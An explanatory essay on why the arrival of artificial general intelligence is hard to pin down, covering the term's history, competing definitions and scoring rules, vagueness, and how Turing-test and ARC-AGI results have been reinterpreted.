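# Why the arrival of artificial general intelligence is hard to recognise, and why AI company leaders may not be believed when they announce it

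## What AGI means and what recognising it would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad and strong as a human's. That description is rough, and no exact definition is generally accepted. Several AI companies say their goal is to build AGI, and people often discuss it as if it will arrive on a particular day.

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Many researchers disagreed. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would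 find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

The systems in dispute are very capable. In November 2026, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can research a topic, build a website, or install and troubleshoot software largely on its own, but it scored only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

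So why did two announcements from people who ought to know settle so little? Part of the answer lies in the word itself.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He thus defined AGI by whether a machine can take a person's place.

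Gubrud also predicted that AI would probably evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, there may never be a moment when a machine matches a person in every ability, and so no obvious time to announce AGI.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, had not heard of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives.

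One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a system like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", the common element that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

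Goertzel nonetheless found fault with all three words of the new name. He objected to "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and to "intelligence" because he thought nobody has a totally clear idea what it means outside some very abstract mathematics. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

For some years, mostly a small community of researchers used the term "AGI". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to training machines for single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it divided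 colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Mainstream researchers, in turn, looked down on the goal. In the 1990s, Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. Even in 2010 the ambition was awkward to state publicly. An account on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis stalling mid-sentence on a San Francisco stage before saying "AGI".

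Companies then took up the term. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of its principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the most widely quoted definition, and it is closer to Gubrud's than to Goertzel's because it is also about taking over human work. Business Standard splits it into two conditions, that the system is capable across many kinds of work and that it does that work without a person directing each step.

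Neither condition is easy to apply. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages, and "outperform humans" could refer to a typical worker or to the best one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also objected to "economically valuable" when she spoke to Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a threshold that looks technical includes a value judgement. On her reading, a change in wages could move the threshold even if the machine stayed the same.

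OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

Meanwhile, the range of abilities people had in mind was shrinking. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and common definitions gradually stopped including physical tasks, as Mitchell told Scientific American. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Astra's skill with spreadsheets and web pages is central evidence under that last definition,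 but it covers at most about half of what Minsky described.

### Breadth, strength and consciousness

Musser uses two examples to show that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) could attempt almost any request but were barely articulate. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the same distinction in a 2023 grading scheme, which puts narrow and general systems on one axis and levels of performance on the other.

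Much of the disagreement over AGI is about how far along each dimension a system has to be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the term was meant to describe generality, and that models gained it by learning language. He argues that predicting the next word well takes both grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model with both can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here. Their case is strong if breadth alone is enough.

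Others want more. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet; it ought to learn better than people do from much less reading. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. These objections are about how a system learns and how original it is, so adding breadth would not address them.

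Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, raises a more radical objection. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. Different problems call for different abilities, and being better at one can mean being worse at another. Young children are flexible, fast learners and poor long-term planners, and the two facts are connected. This only partly undermines the idea of AGI, since Goertzel had already granted that nothing is totally general, and one system can still be broader than another. But it does mean that "as general as a human" describes a particular human mix of strengths and weaknesses, which there is no special reason to expect a machine to reproduce.

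Superintelligence is a higher level than AGI, at which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Legg now describes a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence, which The Decoder set out in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories.

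In practice, AGI and superintelligence may arrive together. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once. It would not tire, it would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and its makers could copy it without educating each copy for 20 years. This may be why people now confuse the two terms. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

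A machine could meet the ordinary definitions of AGI without being conscious. Gubrud writes that AGI systems need not be "conscious", and the Charter definition concerns only what a system does and how independently it does it. Someone who refuses to call a system AGI because it lacks consciousness may be right that it does, but they are using a different definition of AGI.

### What a recognisable event needs

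Some achievements in AI are easy to recognise, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very clear case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on it for roughly six weeks with the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that mechanically checks every logical step. It was about 17 million lines long, as CzechCrunch reported in *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*. A day later, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the code proved the original statement and contained no hidden assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the check independently. They could verify the proof even though no human yet understands why the theorem is true.

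Four things made this work:

- There was a **boundary**. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and a proof either establishes that statement or doesn't.
- There was a way to **measure** which side of the boundary the result fell on, namely Lean.
- Somebody was able to **look**, because outsiders had the code.
- There was an **audience** that accepted the finding, since mathematicians already trusted this kind of check.

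Each of these is a problem for AGI. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the line between machines and humans after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies have lately been trying to erase it. By some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago, and by others, today's systems still lack essential abilities.

Nobody can measure AGI without a settled definition of it. Johnson thinks the public evidence cannot show that Astra is AGI, since there is no stable definition or measure to judge it against. Walsh suspects that there can never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence it would measure is meant to be general. Even the DeepMind scheme, which is more careful than most, does not specify which tasks to use or how many of them a system must manage before it counts as general, as Scientific American noted.

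Outsiders can try a released model, but they see less of what goes on inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, discusses one especially telling sign, which is how much of AI research AI systems now do themselves. The companies are best placed to track this, and outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals, which the report rates as far less reliable. Government review does not necessarily help the public either. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release, and that Brockman declined to elaborate when reporters asked how that process worked.

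Even if everything else were in order, the audience might not accept that AGI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Settling the definitions removes only some of the disagreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, watch AI achieve it, say that no one ever doubted it, and name another. He is criticising people who won't take AI seriously, but people who accept that AI matters and still withhold the word "AGI" can keep changing their test in the same way.

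The reaction to the Riemann proof shows that a clear result in one field does little to settle whether AGI has arrived. Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, said the proof meant that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since it still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, as NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Neither man disputed the proof, but they disagreed about whether it was evidence of superintelligence.

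People can agree on clear cases of AGI without agreeing on an exact boundary. Nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall, but people still agree that basketball players are tall. If AI keeps improving, systems may eventually be so far past every reasonable threshold that the exact line no longer seems worth arguing about. But that agreement would come late, and it wouldn't establish when AGI arrived.

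Altman would rather drop the term AGI, which Information Age quotes him calling an "irrelevant marketing term", but that is hard to do while some government strategies and policies refer to it. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that variable definitions could change how those policies apply. Somebody would then have to decide whether a given system qualifies.

### Three questions that people run together

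Whether AGI exists, whether anyone can tell, and whether other people will believe the person who says so are separate questions. Brockman touched on all three in a single briefing. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might identify Astra as the model that did it, and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

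Whether AGI exists, whether anyone has good evidence of it, and whether people believe it are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023, AGI existed for years while most experts denied it. A company's staff might have excellent evidence about an unreleased system but convince no one because they could not show it. An impressive demonstration could also persuade millions of people that a system is AGI when it falls well short of any serious definition.

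Each question also calls for different evidence. The first can be answered only relative to a definition, so different definitions can give different arrival dates. The second depends on tests and on access to the systems. The third depends heavily on who is speaking and what they stand to gain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman made his remarks, and Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra. It is sensible to give the two men's statements less weight as evidence for that reason, but doing so leaves open what Astra can do.

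## Why different definitions give different arrival dates

The choice of definition can move the arrival date of AGI by years. The chatbots of 2023 were already AGI by one definition, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, fell short of another, scoring 57 out of a required 100. People who agree on everything these models could and couldn't do can still disagree about whether the models were AGI.

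### What each definition counts as arrival

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the economically valuable work it can do. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed measuring this with what he calls the Economic Turing Test. As Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe it in *Pathways to AGI*, an AI agent does a job and passes if the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann considers "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, to have arrived when AI agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

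An advantage of this test is that employers judge with their own money at stake. But it probably gives a late date, because licensing rules or slow-moving firms could delay adoption however capable the machine is. If "work" includes plumbing and nursing, the test also can't be met until there are good robots. A definition based on earnings, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, could instead be met too early. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

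Hendrycks and colleagues instead look at breadth of mental ability, defining AGI as AI with "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this across ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results and that shaped most modern IQ tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

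Many of the tasks are easy for people. One asks the system to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is whether each guess was right. Another asks it to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. The two models they tested had very uneven profiles:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
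| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website for the framework still listed only these two models, so the best-known numerical definition of AGI has no official score for Astra or its rivals.

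*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, proposes a different list of ten abilities. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It leaves out speed, which the team would measure separately. Removing speed alone from the Hendrycks framework raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. The team has not scored any real system, and the profiles they show are hypothetical. They say several of the ten abilities, including learning, still lack good tests.

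In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that developers can produce skill with enough training data, and that skill produced this way is little evidence of an ability to reason. A student who memorised every past paper can get the same exam mark as one who understood the subject in a week, but you'd expect the second student to do better in a new subject. By this standard, AGI arrives when a system can learn unfamiliar skills from little practice, which Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles try to measure. A machine could take over most office jobs before then.

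In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a more abstract definition of intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, meaning every task that one could in principle specify to a computer. This gives a precise scale but doesn't specify where human performance falls on it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the scale for theoretical purposes but defines AGI by median human performance at most cognitive tasks.

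*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) replaced a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes what each level requires. An "Emerging" system is broad but inconsistent, roughly like an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

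One grade is called "Emerging AGI", but *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term AGI for the "Competent" grade, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reads the same scheme as denying that current systems have reached "any level of genuine AGI". So people can use the grades to describe a system's ability more precisely, but they still have to argue about which grade should count as AGI.

The earliest date, 2023, comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, whose definition requires breadth but almost no minimum level of skill. The language models of the time could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that brings much broader abilities with it. But people can lose their speech to brain damage and still do maths, play chess and compose music. He replies that language models don't separate language from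 reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

### Combining strengths and weaknesses into one verdict

Definitions that cover many abilities need a rule for turning a list of scores into a yes or no. A hypothetical system might score 95 out of 100 in eight domains, 60 in one and 10 in another. If the pass mark for AGI is 80, the system passes when its scores are combined by arithmetic mean, which is (8 × 95 + 60 + 10) ÷ 10 = 83.

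The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which penalises low scores more heavily. It comes to about 72, so the system fails by that rule. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalises low scores even more. The strictest rule uses only the score from the weakest domain.

Now suppose the two weak domains each improve by 10 points a year until they reach 95, while the others stay where they are:

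| Rule | Score today | When it reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 83 | Already has |
| Geometric mean | 72 | Year 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | Year 3 |
| Weakest domain | 10 | Year 7 |

The same system, measured on one set of tests, gets four arrival dates, the last of them seven years away. The result also depends on how the domains are weighted. If the weakest domain counts for a fifth of the total and the other nine share the rest equally, the arithmetic mean drops to about 75 and the system fails even under the most lenient rule.

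A real system's total score also depends on how its domain scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recombined the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published. GPT-5 scored 58 with the arithmetic mean (a point above the published total) and 16 with the geometric mean. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results across a range of rules from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean, gave 24.

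The 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, the same scores would give about 39. The general point still holds. Fourati also simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory score was 30% instead of zero. That change adds only three points to the arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean to about 55. If AGI were defined by a geometric mean, one advance in memory could bring its date forward by a lot.

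Fourati argues for strictness because abilities depend on each other. People with an extreme deficit in one ability usually struggle in general, and the weakest component of a complex machine often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, even though they use the arithmetic mean. They warn that a system could score 90 despite having no long-term memory, which would be a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

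Their own threshold avoids the problem because a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 in every domain, so every rule gives the same result. But this standard is very demanding. They say that 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

Researchers also disagree about what the scores should include. A model with no lasting memory can keep notes or reread a very long record of its earlier work, and AGI would arrive sooner if this counted as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is a bit like deciding that someone becomes more intelligent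 when you hand them a calculator.

### Why there may be no exact date

Even if everyone agreed on one definition and one way of combining the scores, there could be no exact date, because definitions of AGI use words like "most" and "about as good as", which have no precise cutoff.

Philosophers study this problem through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. Ten thousand grains of sand piled together make a heap. If you take one grain from a heap, you still have a heap. If you repeat that step 9,999 times, you have to conclude that a single grain is a heap, which is absurd.

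Removing a single grain never seems to make a difference to whether something is a heap, and philosophers still disagree about what goes wrong in the argument. Some think a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. Others think something can be more or less of a heap, or that the middle cases have no definite answer. Very few conclude that heaps don't exist.

A series of AI models could run from one that can barely finish a sentence to one that outdoes every human expert at everything, with each model only slightly better than the one before. The first model clearly isn't AGI and the last one clearly is, but no single update looks like the one that produced AGI. AGI can therefore arrive without a specific arrival date.

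Someone who defines AGI in terms of jobs and someone who defines it in terms of language will look for it in different years. Vagueness is a separate problem: because their words are vague, each of them will find a period rather than a day.

People can still fix a cut-off, as the law does with the voting age. Nobody becomes politically mature on their eighteenth birthday, but the cut-off works because everyone in the country uses the same one. The percentiles in *Levels of AGI* could work the same way if enough people adopted them, but so far not enough have.

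### Whether "human-level" means anything definite

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison", not a definition. People differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on or how to combine the results. People aren't fully general either, since they are very bad at large-scale arithmetic.

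Majumdar instead writes AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system, T is the set of tasks it might face, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the way of scoring performance, and B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar argues that if any of these is left out, "A is AGI" is undefined, and so neither true nor false. Majumdar therefore calls predictions that AGI will arrive in a certain year "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the scoring.

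The theorems that support this prove less than the conclusion suggests. One shows that a system can be AGI under one mix of tasks but not under another. To prove it, Majumdar compares a mix containing only a task the system does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. A single task isn't a sensible test of general intelligence, so the theorem shows that the mix can matter, but not that two reasonable mixes would give different results.

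Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. The proof adds tasks that the system fails, but it works only if their share exceeds the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks, a system that passes every current task still counts as AGI until failures make up more than 10% of the new mix. A system that already fails 9% could lose that status after a change of just over 1%. Small changes therefore matter for systems close to the pass mark, which is true of any test that has one.

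Another theorem is that a system cannot be robust if some disturbance ever harms its performance by more than a set amount. Majumdar states it for any tolerated failure rate below 100%, but the last step of the proof is valid only if that rate is zero. Even if no computer program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI, as the paper also concludes, people could still test one particular system on a large sample of tasks and report a margin of error.

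It is reasonable to ask people who compare AI with humans to say which humans and which tasks they mean, and Burnell and colleagues show that this can be done. Their baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. The result for each ability is the percentage of those people that the system outperforms. A forecast such as "above the median on all ten abilities by 2030" could turn out true or false, so it is not a category error. It also doesn't matter that people are bad at some things, because the system is compared with people and not with a perfect problem-solver.

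Even a definite baseline can be misleading. Being above the median on all ten abilities is harder than it sounds, because most people are below the median at something. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass (a half multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it would still be a minority. A machine could therefore be better than most people overall and still not count as "human-level".

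Other definitions compare AI with other kinds of people. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, *From AGI to ASI* uses the median person, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a highly proficient, well-educated adult. All three standards are clear enough to use, and they will give different dates.

### The case that AGI is already here

Some scholars think "AGI" clearly applies now, even though the term is vague. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes them as accepting that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". But they think people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator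 doesn't.

They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then drop requirements that no individual person meets, such as being perfect or mastering every field. They also don't require the system to work the way a brain does.

The remaining option is to judge AI by its behaviour, which is how people judge each other. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. For this tier, the authors can point to an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier is expert performance, which includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. Nine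 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the authors held that the models had reached the lower two tiers.

Their argument is good against anyone who demands more of machines than of people, and it also gives them an answer to Chollet. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took one year. That seems right about chess but less convincing about general intelligence, because being able to learn a new game quickly is a large part of what people mean by "general".

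Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have mistaken test results for real-world flexibility. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently. This is evidence that models and people can reach the same answer by judging in different ways.

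Some of their other arguments are weaker. They used some fairly obscure problems to dismiss AI's mathematical results as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques. That claim is much harder to defend after the Riemann proof. They also accuse others of redefining AGI, including in economic terms, and say that it originally meant robust competence across many environments. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about taking over human work.

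Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that people and language models are not comparable, because nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, whereas engineers built language models to predict text, and that mechanism is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, Vannacci wants evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. People would also still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, so explaining how a machine works does not show that it lacks intelligence.

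The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the worry in a comment at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. Good answers are evidence of intelligence only when intelligence is the best explanation for them, and Maudlin thinks our knowledge of how computers produce answers changes which explanation is best. The worry matters if AGI is supposed to be a kind of mind, but much less under the Charter's definition.

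Two other readers found gaps in the argument itself. Daniel Story noticed that the authors define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but call that standard biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body. Will Conner thought the authors had dealt too quickly with the objection that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. The authors had answered that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question.

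That may be true of intelligence, but OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". An oracle that waits for questions would not qualify, however good its answers were. Chen and his colleagues could therefore be completely right about the models of early 2026, and AGI would still not have arrived by the Charter's definition.

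## Why passing a test has not settled the question

Researchers could avoid arguing over definitions by agreeing in advance on a test that only a generally intelligent machine could pass. They have proposed tests like this since 1950. Machines have now passed some of the best-known ones, but each time many researchers have concluded that the test measured something narrower than general intelligence.

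### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to discuss usefully, so in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

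The first rigorous pass came about 25 years later than that, from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness in five-minute chats. Some of the AI systems had instructions to play a character, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the results of 1,023 games:

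| AI system | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without character | 21% |

Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its score without adding to its knowledge. GPT-4o scored no higher than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. No sensible test of intelligence would rate those two equally, so the scores must depend heavily on something other than intelligence.

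The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake or didn't know something, so a machine could improve its chances by hiding what it knew.

Longer conversations didn't help interrogators much. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they still chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time when chats lasted 15 minutes.

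People mostly reacted by reinterpreting the test. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and he thinks it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Even Chen and his colleagues, who argue that AGI is already here, count a pass only towards the lowest tier of their case.

### From coloured grids to unexplained games

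François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles went through the same sequence faster. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called it the most important unsolved AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) in the world. Later that month, OpenAI's o3 model made a breakthrough on it. Chollet then commented that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI" (quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

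A second version with harder puzzles followed in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, but by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had meanwhile changed the format. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games, some released in March 2026 and others held back for testing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions or stated goals, so the player has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge would be of little use.

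To measure human performance, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at games they had never seen, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but that this gave one lucky run too much influence.

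An AI system's score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number the system takes, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%, according to ARC Prize's data. A system that scores 100% has therefore done far better than an ordinary member of the public would.

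In March 2026 the best of four leading AI models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system could get about that score by completing only the deliberately easy first level in one game out of ten.

ARC Prize later studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models to see what was going wrong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket before pouring to copy the target picture.

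Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong about the leading models.

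### Why Astra had two scores

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use during a test.

In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes after each move and loses the rest of its reasoning. The second harness used features that OpenAI had built for its own models. These features preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long.

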